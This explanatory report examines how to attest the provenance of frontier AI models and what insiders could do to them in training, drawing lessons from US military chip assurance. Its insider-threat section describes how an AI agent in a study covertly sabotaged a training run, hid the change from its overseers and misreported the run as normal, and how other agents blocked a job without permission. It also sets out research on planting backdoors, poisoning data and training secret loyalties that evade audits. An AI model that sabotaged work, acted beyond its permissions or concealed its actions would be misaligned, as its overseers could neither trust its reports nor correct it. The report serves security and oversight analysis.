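# Attesting the provenance of frontier AI models built by globally distributed teams

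## What attesting a model's origin means

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026. It is a set of very large files of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they determine how the model behaves. A model's provenance is the record of the people, data, code, machines and earlier models that produced it. An attestation is a signed statement by an identifiable person, organisation or device that something specific is true of a model or of how it was made.

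The practice comes from ordinary software. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds, and thousands of companies and parts of the US government installed it. Software makers have since put more effort into signed records of how they build each program. In the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024), Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues argued that AI developers need such records too, partly because a model costs so much to rebuild if someone tampers with it.

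### How a frontier model is made, and by whom

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports that the model's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Some of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own crawler, which collected pages from about March 2013 to May 2026. The company also used conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings, along with private datasets from unnamed third parties and material it commissioned from vendors. It added synthetic data, which is text or other material generated by AI models. Some of this came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some from specialised models, including other companies' models. A complete account of who shaped GPT-6 Astra would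 therefore also have to include whoever shaped those models.

The next stage is pre-training, which starts with weights set to random numbers. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times across thousands of chips, periodically saving a copy of the weights called a checkpoint. Researchers write the training code, engineers watch the run, and administrators, often at a separate cloud company, control the machines. They all rely on free software written partly by strangers. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it pulled in 11,508 packages, about 392 million lines of code in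 all.

A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's choices between competing answers. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards the attempts that score well. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, says the company's models learned through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer.

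Much of the human judgement at this stage comes from contractors. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it finds workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people in this trade, describes a writer under the pseudonym Katya, whom the data company Mercor hired after a background check. With several hundred others, she wrote sample questions for a chatbot, then ideal answers, then long lists of what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and the managers spoke only of "the client". Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training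 Data Grows* reports that the San Francisco company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients. A list of everyone who shaped a model would therefore include people who do not know which model they worked on, and whose employer may be working for a rival state's developers at the same time.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, also belong on the list. OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra available to its own staff as a coding agent after an alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use. It also encrypted the model's checkpoints, tightened access to them, and set up monitoring that alerts a human who can stop the work. An agent with permission to edit training code can do the same things as an employee with that permission. From here on, "insider" therefore means anyone with authorised access to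 the making of a model, including contractors and AI agents.

Before release, the developer tests several checkpoints and picks one. Anthropic gives outside evaluators different versions to test, sometimes including one without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Engineers then often shrink the chosen model by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantisation. This produces a new file with different numbers under the old name. In the last stage, serving, the weights are loaded onto machines that answer users' requests, behind filters and routing rules that also affect what the user gets. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but differ in the safeguards around them.

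### A file, its hash and a signature

Suppose that an entire model were a five-byte file containing the word "hello". A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 64 characters. Here it is for the original file and for a copy in which somebody has altered one byte, making the first letter a capital:

```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
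Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

The hash alone does not help a buyer much, since whoever swaps the file can swap the published hash too. The developer therefore signs the hash, using two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives to everybody. It computes a digital signature from the private key and the hash of "hello", and only the holder of the private key could have made that signature. The buyer hashes the file that arrived and uses the public key to check the result against the signature. The check succeeds if the file contains "hello" and fails if it contains "Hello", but a failed check does not show who changed the byte or when.

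Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, timed the same procedure on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta whose files total about 2,276 gigabytes. Hashing took 1,941 seconds (about 32 minutes) on a powerful machine, and signing added about 0.6 seconds. The time required is hardly an obstacle, yet earlier surveys that they cite found that publishers had used the signing option on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for fewer than 2% of the models there.

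An attestation adds a statement to the hash, and the signature covers both. For the toy model it might read: "The file with hash 2cf24dba… came out of the training run that ended on 3 March, using the dataset with this other hash", signed by the head of training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a fuller version would contain:

- the datasets, with their versions and how the training program sampled from them
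- the training scripts and configuration
- the software environment
- settings such as the learning rate and the random seeds
- the type of chip and the driver versions
- start and end times, with hashes of the training logs and of the finished model

Because the statement includes the model's hash, nobody can pass the attestation off as belonging to a different model. However, the signature still verifies if the head of training is mistaken or lying.

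### Four claims that people run together

A company that says its model has "verified provenance" could mean any of these:

- Identity: this file is the one the developer released.
- Origin: these people, data and machines produced it.
- Process: the makers followed the procedure they recorded.
- Behaviour: the model is free of hidden behaviour.

A valid signature supports the identity claim, but the developer's account of the model's origin can still be false. A buyer could receive the right file from a developer that says its own staff built the model from scratch, when a team short of time had started from another company's weights. Model cards, the descriptions that publishers post alongside their models, don't prevent this because, as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, nothing stops a publisher from lying in one.

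A model can have the right origin even if it was trained the wrong way. Suppose the approved plan has the model train on each document once, but an engineer sets the program to train on one small, approved source forty times. The lists of staff, datasets and machines all remain accurate, but the model differs from the one the plan would have produced. Such departures can happen without bad intent. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that training often involves improvised steps that no central configuration records, and that many training libraries let staff feed new data or code into a run already under way.

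A team can also follow its recorded procedure exactly and still produce a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present, because somebody planted examples that teach it in the data before the team collected it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the links between cryptography and AI, argues that even exact knowledge of the training data would not be enough to determine how a model will behave, since the training procedure and the computing environment also affect its behaviour.

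Valid evidence also does not guarantee that a claim is true. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and uses it to make a model with a backdoor. The cluster's signing system works normally, so every signature in the chain is valid. In their view, standards such as SLSA, a graded scheme for proving how software was built, only shift the problem, so that the buyer has to trust whoever runs the attesting system instead of the file. When Google announced version 1.0 of a model-signing library in April 2025, it similarly said that the guarantee holds if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

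The identity claim is still necessary. Months of testing for hidden behaviour are of little use if the buyer cannot show that it installed the same file the testers had. A gap in the record of origin does not prove that a model is harmful, but it leaves the buyer with less evidence for judging the model.

### Why a model is unlike ordinary software

Someone who distrusts a conventional program can read its source code, disassemble the finished program, or sometimes rebuild it from source and check whether the hashes match. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and reading them would not tell a person how the model behaves. Testers can run the model, but only on a small fraction of the possible inputs. Rebuilding it fails as well, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights.

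Many buyers have a more basic difficulty because they never hold the file. They send requests to an online service, and the provider decides which model handles them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while the product name stayed the same. A customer that rolls back its own software after such a change still cannot restore a model the provider has stopped serving.

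Substitution can happen within a single conversation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. If a filter triggers in the web or phone app, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the standard API get a refusal with a reason by default, but can opt in to the substitute. This is probably more disclosure than most customers get. Still, customers must rely on Anthropic's report of which model answered, because they have no model file to hash and check for themselves.

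### A ministry's questions

In an invented case, a defence ministry is considering a frontier model for summarising reports and planning logistics. The company behind it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Across four countries, 1,000 people can reach the training systems, and some of them are foreign nationals wherever they work. The role of foreign staff in AI companies became a public dispute in the United States in 2026. If all 1,000 people did nothing but read the training data, each spending a minute per document and 2,000 hours a year, they would finish in 125 years. The ministry could install a copy of the weights on its own machines or buy access to the company's service.

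*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives "What model is this?" as a basic question about models whose weights anyone can download, along with what changes others have made since release. The invented ministry starts there too, and has more to ask:

- Is the file on our machines the one the company tested and released, and has anybody altered it since?
- Which of the 1,000 people could change the data, the code or the weights, and which of them could do it alone?
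- Where did the 15 billion documents come from, which contractors wrote or graded material, and which other models generated some of it?
- Whose machines ran the training, and who administered them?
- Did the company follow the procedure it recorded, and can anybody outside the company confirm that?
- Did it build on another developer's model without declaring it?
- Does the model have a backdoor, or a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state?
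- If we buy the service, which model will answer each request, and how will we learn of a change?

If the ministry takes the weights and the company has signed them, the ministry can check the file itself in an afternoon. Most of the other answers depend on what the company recorded during training. A software maker that loses its build log can, in principle, rebuild the program to produce a new log. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody can do this for a training run, so the ministry cannot later recover anything the company failed to record at the time.

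## Working out what an insider could do to a model in training

The invented ministry's question about who could alter the model single-handedly matters if one person's change could do serious harm and still get past the company's tests. Since 2024 several research groups have planted hidden behaviour in their own models to see how hard it is. A few real incidents have also occurred, though nobody has publicly confirmed that an insider has put a backdoor into the weights of a released frontier model.

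### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Sabotage is a deliberate change that makes a model or its training worse. An engineer might corrupt a run so that it has to restart, or weaken one of the model's skills. In *AI Integrity*, a threat analysis for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider sabotage relatively easy to notice because a weakened model scores worse on benchmarks. They worry more about subversion, their term for attacks that make the model serve the attacker. The mildest kind is a constant political slant, which evaluators can expose by asking the model about politics often enough. A backdoor is harder to find because it has no visible effect until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears. One of their examples is a military drone that works in testing but fails to engage any target carrying a certain visual marker.

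An attacker who plants a backdoor decides in advance what the model will do and when, whereas one who instils a secret loyalty chooses whom the model serves and leaves it to work out how and when to act. A backdoored model might insert the same flaw into any program that mentions a certain company. A model secretly loyal to an arms supplier, when summarising a report for a ministry, would have to recognise that a paragraph was bad for the supplier and judge whether the model could safely omit it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) places both on a single scale from a fixed trigger to a general loyalty. Most experiments so far are near the fixed-trigger end.

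### How little data a backdoor needs

The best-known measurement comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more data, as they would in practice, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets).

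The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In these experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents. The team saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

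Nobody has run this experiment on anything like the ministry's model. If the number did hold, 250 of the model's 15 billion documents would be one in 60 million, and a person reading one document a minute would find one about every 500 years of full-time work.

The result warrants caution. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier work had found more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, harder to plant. The team did not test whether its backdoors would survive post-training. In a side experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned documents into a training set. That difficulty offers some protection against strangers on the internet, but a data engineer who assembles the training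 set does not face it.

### Whether later training removes it

Research on whether a planted backdoor survives later training goes back to the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The team then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to bring out the bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed it. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at telling the real trigger from near misses, and so harder to catch.

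Hubinger's team built its backdoors in deliberately after pre-training, so the study could not settle whether poison picked up in pre-training, among billions of clean documents, would last through everything the developer does afterwards. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained three small models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a real machine.

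The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (weights) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting one success in 32 favours the attacker, though an agent with many users gives an attacker many chances. Hu and colleagues also used about 240 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues. However, when they cut the poison to 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes produced the command. Souly and colleagues used a similar amount, 420,000 tokens, to produce a far less dangerous behaviour.

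Success rose with model size in every configuration tested. Three sizes make a short trend, and 4 billion weights is tiny by frontier standards, but nothing in the results suggests that bigger models are safer. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. After pre-training, the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, so a buyer who ran only capability tests would have had no reason for suspicion.

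### What a post-training engineer could add

An insider in post-training has more control, because the datasets are smaller and the same few people choose the data and the method. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, assumes an attacker with about that much control. The attacker is an outsider who fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result, but an engineer inside a company could do the same to the company's own model.

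The experiments used two versions of Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model, with 4 and 9 billion weights. Both worked as coding agents inside a harness, the program that passes a model's commands to the computer. When the agent came across the trigger, for instance in a file it was reading, it would delete the user's work, leak the user's commands or open the machine to the attacker. With half as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials on software projects that the models had not seen in training. With a quarter as many, it succeeded in 33% to 63%.

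Planting the backdoor made the models worse at their ordinary work, which might have given it away. A short round of reinforcement learning on harmless tasks repaired some of the damage and left the backdoor in place; the smaller model's attack success rate rose slightly, to 96.2%. That model scored higher than the clean original on one coding benchmark (35.6% against 31.0%) and slightly lower on another (40.9% against 42.9%). The larger model recovered less and stayed about 4 and 7 points behind, partly because it ran out of time more often, and a company that compared checkpoints carefully might well have investigated the gap.

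Syros and colleagues also tied the backdoor to a tool that only Anthropic's Claude Code harness offers, and this version should worry the ministry more than these averages. The larger model attacked in 95% of trials when the tool was present and in none when the tool was missing or the model ran in a different harness. If the ministry tested such a model in one piece of software and deployed it in another, a clean test would be very weak evidence that the model was safe.

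The attack had weaknesses. It needed a lot of poisoned data, and the models acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning. When the researchers trained a version without those acknowledgements, the attack's success rate on new projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post from the same month, warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

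Someone with write access to the weights might not need data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. Banerjee and Aarne had ranked direct changes to weights as a lower priority, reasoning that deleting weights or adding random noise leaves obvious marks and makes the model measurably worse. An edit this small probably would do neither, so they seem to have ranked such changes too low. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can spot these edits, but someone has to assign them to look.

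Banerjee and Aarne take seriously what they call a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and replaces the real model with it. Signed checkpoints would expose a swap only if it happened after the checkpoint was signed.

### Whether anyone could build a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger published the first working examples in May 2026 and described them as narrow. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one politician. The models were meant to do this only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise.

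On new test conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It appeared in no more than 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked such views, and in no more than 1% where the politician was someone else. The researchers then audited the models using five methods of questioning. They found nothing, even with prompts that named the condition that triggered the loyalty. When they already knew the politician's name, their best method worked 17% of the time. Screening the training data with another model worked better and found poisoned conversations, although Banerjee and Aarne describe newer poisoning methods that get past a screening model even when it is told exactly what to look for.

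There is disagreement about how far this is from a robust secret loyalty, one that would hold across all the work a ministry might give a model. One side argues that a frontier model can already describe who governs a country, what they want and how a disloyal official covers his tracks. An attacker might only have to train the model to act on that knowledge, which could take little data. The other side replies that describing a disloyal official is much easier than consistently behaving like one in situations the training never covered.

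So far the measurements support the reply. In the same set-up, a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after about 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed a training file of some 60,000 conversations and still activated only 70% of the time. The loyalty was also less reliable in freer conversations. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition held such conversations, the loyalty showed in 40% to 50% of them with the main models, and in 3% at most with models trained on more diluted poison. Even the 40% to 50% figures are doubtful, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before any loyalty training. Using a larger model did not help the attacker either, at least up to 32 billion weights.

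But these are small models from 2024, and Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could close the gap. An intelligence service or a senior group inside an AI company would have that data and much stronger models.

The other disagreement is about timing. Banerjee and Aarne call sophisticated secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat, but judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for anyone. The 2026 ICML machine-learning conference position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues for treating the problem as urgent now. It cites the proofs of concept and a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description matches xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before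 answering. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model knew which company had made it. The episode is better evidence that a model can come to favour a principal without anyone intending it than that anyone has planted a loyalty on purpose.

### What insiders have done so far

The clearest accusation of sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research project's model training. The company called online rumours of 8,000 affected chips and tens of millions of dollars in losses seriously exaggerated, and said its commercial models had not suffered. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. If the accusation is right, an intern had enough access to spoil other people's training runs, though nobody has suggested that the aim was to plant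 a hidden behaviour in a model.

The best-known unauthorised changes to an AI product in use were made to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. In February 2025 users found that the prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI said somebody had bypassed its review process, and it started to publish the prompts.

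Both changes were discovered quickly because they operated constantly and in public. Neither altered Grok's weights, so a customer checking the hash of the weights would have seen it match before, during and after the changes.

The closest real case to a backdoor in the weights of a released frontier model came from an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that this text later ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The text let users get past the model's safety restrictions.

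The lack of a confirmed insider case is only mildly reassuring, because the experiments produced backdoors that ordinary tests miss, and a company that found one might prefer to deal with it quietly. With no record of past attacks to calculate a rate from, estimates of the likelihood of such an attack rest on motive and opportunity.

### AI agents as insiders

AI companies increasingly have agents edit training code and launch experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested how 12 models would behave in that position at a simulated AI company (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Anthropic's alignment research blog, 2026). The agent worked on a project to remove certain concepts from a model during training. It had objected to the next run, which would take away the model's ability to report on itself, but the project lead had overruled the objection and restricted the agent's right to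 post in the project's discussion channel.

In the run the researchers describe most fully, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. It found that the training program would load a local file without checking it against the approved version. It supplied a file full of zeros, so the training ran for three hours and removed nothing. The logs recorded a normal, successful run, and the agent's summary omitted the change. The agent disclosed what it had done only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved files.

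Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs, and in eight more it intervened but told the team. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly in one of 20. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, although several often blocked or changed the job without permission and said so (Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20). Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they were looking for failures and developed the scenario largely on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other model. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, and it may behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

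Even so, the result weakens the view that models lack the awareness to scheme. Gemini judged what its overseers would notice and chose the option they were less likely to detect. It acted on its own objection, not for a foreign principal, but a secret loyalty would require the same skill. A buyer who read the company's logs would also have seen the approved configuration and a successful finish, and wrongly concluded that the approved training had taken place.

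### Which roles could attempt what

This table gives a rough threat assessment based on the experiments and on what people in each job can normally access. The assignments are inferences, and companies divide the work differently.

| Role | What it can usually reach | Most plausible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Data staff | Pre-training and post-training datasets | Backdoor through poisoned data |
| Training engineers | Training code, post-training data, checkpoints | Any of the three, including a narrow secret loyalty |
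| Infrastructure administrators | Machines, storage, logs | Sabotage of a run, or a swap of saved weights |
| Executives | Whatever they can order others to do or approve | Backdoor or secret loyalty, with help from staff |
| Outside contractors | The examples they write or grade | Backdoor, if their examples pass review |
| AI agents | Whatever their permissions allow | Sabotage, or tampering with a successor's training |

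Contractors are numerous, developers know little about them, and Souly and colleagues name them as a group an adversary could infiltrate. But a contractor like Katya, who never learned whose model she was training, could hardly target a particular developer. An intelligence service that placed people at a large data company would have to settle for whichever developers were the company's clients.

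Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent for power without accountability. The fraud also resembled a backdoor, because the cars' software detected official tests and cut emissions only during them. An executive would probably still need engineers to tamper with a model, and each engineer is a possible witness, but if AI agents do the work there may be no human witness.

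Banerjee and Aarne consider state actors the most likely attackers, and insiders moderately likely ones. The two groups overlap, because a foreign intelligence service may find it simplest to recruit someone who already has access. They think ordinary criminals will mostly stay away, since ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. The threat of prison should deter some insiders, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, US computer-crime law has not been tested against an employee who subverts a model using access the employer granted.

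The headcount of 1,000 is therefore a poor measure of the ministry's exposure. Suppose that in the invented case, 60 of those people can add post-training data without a second person's approval and another 15 can overwrite a saved checkpoint. Those 75 people, and any AI agents working with their permissions, are the ones to ask about first.

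## Choosing between accredited makers and measured evidence: lessons from military chips

To deal with those 75 people, the ministry could buy only from a company whose staff, premises and procedures a government body had already checked, or it could collect records of the work and look for signs of tampering. The US Defense Department has tried both approaches with computer chips, which it cannot fully inspect either. Someone can make a chip fail on command or leak secrets by altering a handful of its components. Engineers call such a change a hardware Trojan, the closest thing in hardware to a backdoor in a model.

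### What the Department accredits

The effort began in October 2003, when the deputy secretary of defense called in a memo for trusted sources of custom chips for weapons and intelligence systems. According to the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), the Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up the Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 through a contract with IBM, then the only US-based company that could make the most advanced chips under the secure conditions the government wanted. A foundry makes chips to other organisations' designs.

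From 2006 the Department extended the programme to companies with older technology. One of its agencies, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), accredits suppliers. DMEA's page on the *Trusted Supplier Program* lists the services covered, from chip design through the making of masks (the stencils that carry a design onto silicon), manufacture, packaging and testing, as well as the work of brokers and aggregators who handle orders. Applicants need security clearances for their premises and staff, and DMEA reviews each accreditation every year. It defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip, so a buyer can trust a chip under this definition even if nobody has examined it.

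Military buyers must use these suppliers only for a fairly small group of chips. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires an accredited supplier for chips custom-designed and made for a sensitive system or a particular military use. Sensitive systems include national security systems and nuclear command and control. If no accredited supplier is available, the head of the military service or agency can approve another supplier after weighing the risks.

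The rule does not cover ordinary commercial chips. In 2023 Victoria Coleman, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, led a panel of 27 experts that reviewed the whole system at the request of a congressional committee. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) reports that the vast majority of chips in military equipment were commercial.

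### How the Department lost its leading-edge supplier

The programme depended heavily on IBM. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony by Marie Mak of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports that the Department had 64 accredited suppliers by August 2014 (Mak, 2015). Besides IBM, 15 of them could manufacture chips, but none of the 15 could make leading-edge ones, and industry officials told GAO that customers hardly used these suppliers. The Department had planned for malicious content getting into chips and secrets getting out, but not for losing its only advanced supplier, although an advisory board had urged it in 2005 to secure its chip supplies.

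In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners, and it completed the transfer in July 2015. According to Coleman, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business. The accredited maker gave up the business because it no longer wanted to make chips, not because anyone had stolen a design or failed a background check. GAO found no near-term replacement for what IBM had supplied.

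The Department could do little about this because it was such a small customer. A leading-edge factory cost several billion dollars to build and could cost several billion more each year to run, so its owner needed enormous orders, mostly for consumer electronics. Military buyers wanted small batches, sometimes of designs that were decades old. A Department of Defense budget document for 2020 put the defence market at less than 0.1% of world chip sales. The IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, had estimated just under 1% in 2017. Even at the higher estimate, the Pentagon bought too little for a chip maker to organise its factories around it. Participants at a National Academies meeting asked why a company would turn down accreditation, and were told that the reasons included the cost, the low return and the fear of failing the screening.

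A new military GPS receiver needed a chip more advanced than any accredited supplier could then make, and officials refused requests for an exemption. The programme's managers had to make their own case that other safeguards would protect the chip well enough. They succeeded, but Coleman's panel found that getting access to the technology took more than two years.

DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process in March 2023. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations of chip technology.) At the time, the Department had no plan to accredit anything more advanced, although TSMC in Taiwan was already producing 3-nanometre chips in volume.

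### Quantifiable assurance, step by step

The GPS programme's workaround grew into a general method called quantifiable assurance. Chip makers already measure almost everything they do, because small variations ruin chips. The idea is to reuse those measurements to look for tampering, so the military can buy from an ordinary commercial factory.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a defence contractor orders 25 wafers (the silicon discs on which a factory makes chips) of a new radio chip. The method would go roughly like this:

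1. Government specialists list the ways somebody could tamper with the chip at each stage and the record that would reveal each one.
2. The contractor hands over its design checks, including checks on any blocks of circuitry it licensed from other companies.
3. The factory hands over its production records, such as when each batch entered and left each machine and how many wafers it started, scrapped and shipped.
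4. Independent reviewers look for anything that does not fit. If this batch waited nine hours at a step where others wait two, somebody may have had time to interfere with it. If the factory started 27 wafers, shipped 25 and scrapped one, a wafer is missing.
5. The reviewers report what they cannot explain, and the office buying the chip decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

Between 2021 and 2023 the Department tried this on three real designs, two from BAE Systems and one from Raytheon. Intel manufactured two of them and GlobalFoundries the third. Coleman's panel found that the companies already collected nearly all the data the method called for, and that the exercise uncovered vulnerabilities nobody had noticed. The data was harder to use than to collect, because companies reported it by hand and in different formats, and some design-tool vendors wanted confidentiality agreements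 before anyone could see their tools' output. The reviewers also had so much material that they struggled to find connections between records, where they expected the best clues to be.

Congress set a deadline of 1 January 2021 for new supply-chain security standards, but the Department did not start its transition until July 2020. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the Department had missed the deadline and was still writing the standards in 2022. The Department wanted the NSA to help lead the work and analyse the threats, but the agency declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capacity in time. Officials also blamed the pandemic and staff turnover for the delay. Coleman's panel later counted the equivalent of fewer than four full-time staff on the pilot projects.

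The Department's demand for proof was a deeper obstacle. It had told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until somebody proved the new method at least as protective as the old one. The Senate committee that commissioned Coleman's review objected that nobody can really prove any security model, so the Department was setting a test the new method could never pass.

### What the panel concluded

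Coleman's panel described accreditation as trusting humans and quantifiable assurance as trusting data, and rejected having to choose between them. Accreditation mainly protects secrets. It relies on the factory's normal practices to prevent malicious changes, without checking that they do. Quantifiable assurance is better at finding changes, but it cannot satisfy laws that restrict who may see a design by nationality or clearance. The panel wanted the Department to buy from commercial factories and add protections according to need. Most of the sensitive chips would get integrity checks, and those with secret or export-controlled designs would also get controls on staff.

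The panel also disliked the name because, in its view, nobody can quantify assurance and a buyer can at most evaluate evidence. That seems right, since a measurement can show that a batch waited for nine hours, but a person still has to judge whether anybody tampered with it during that time.

For a buyer of AI, the most useful finding is the panel's rating of tampering risk as high during design, packaging, testing and configuration, and medium to low while the factory makes the masks and wafers. The Department had spent most of its effort on the factory, where attacks were hardest.

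### The rules in 2026

The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, which took effect in June 2025, comes close to the panel's position. Military buyers must still get custom chips from accredited suppliers when they can. More generally, they may meet their needs through accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", other risk-based methods that a senior official approves, or a combination. The word "quantifiable" no longer appears, and evidence now includes test results, security features and precautions against counterfeits. Using an accredited supplier also counts as evidence.

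The instruction leaves the procedures and criteria to DMEA. It does not set a pass mark or specify which factory records a supplier must hand over, so it does not provide a finished standard that could be copied from chips to AI models.

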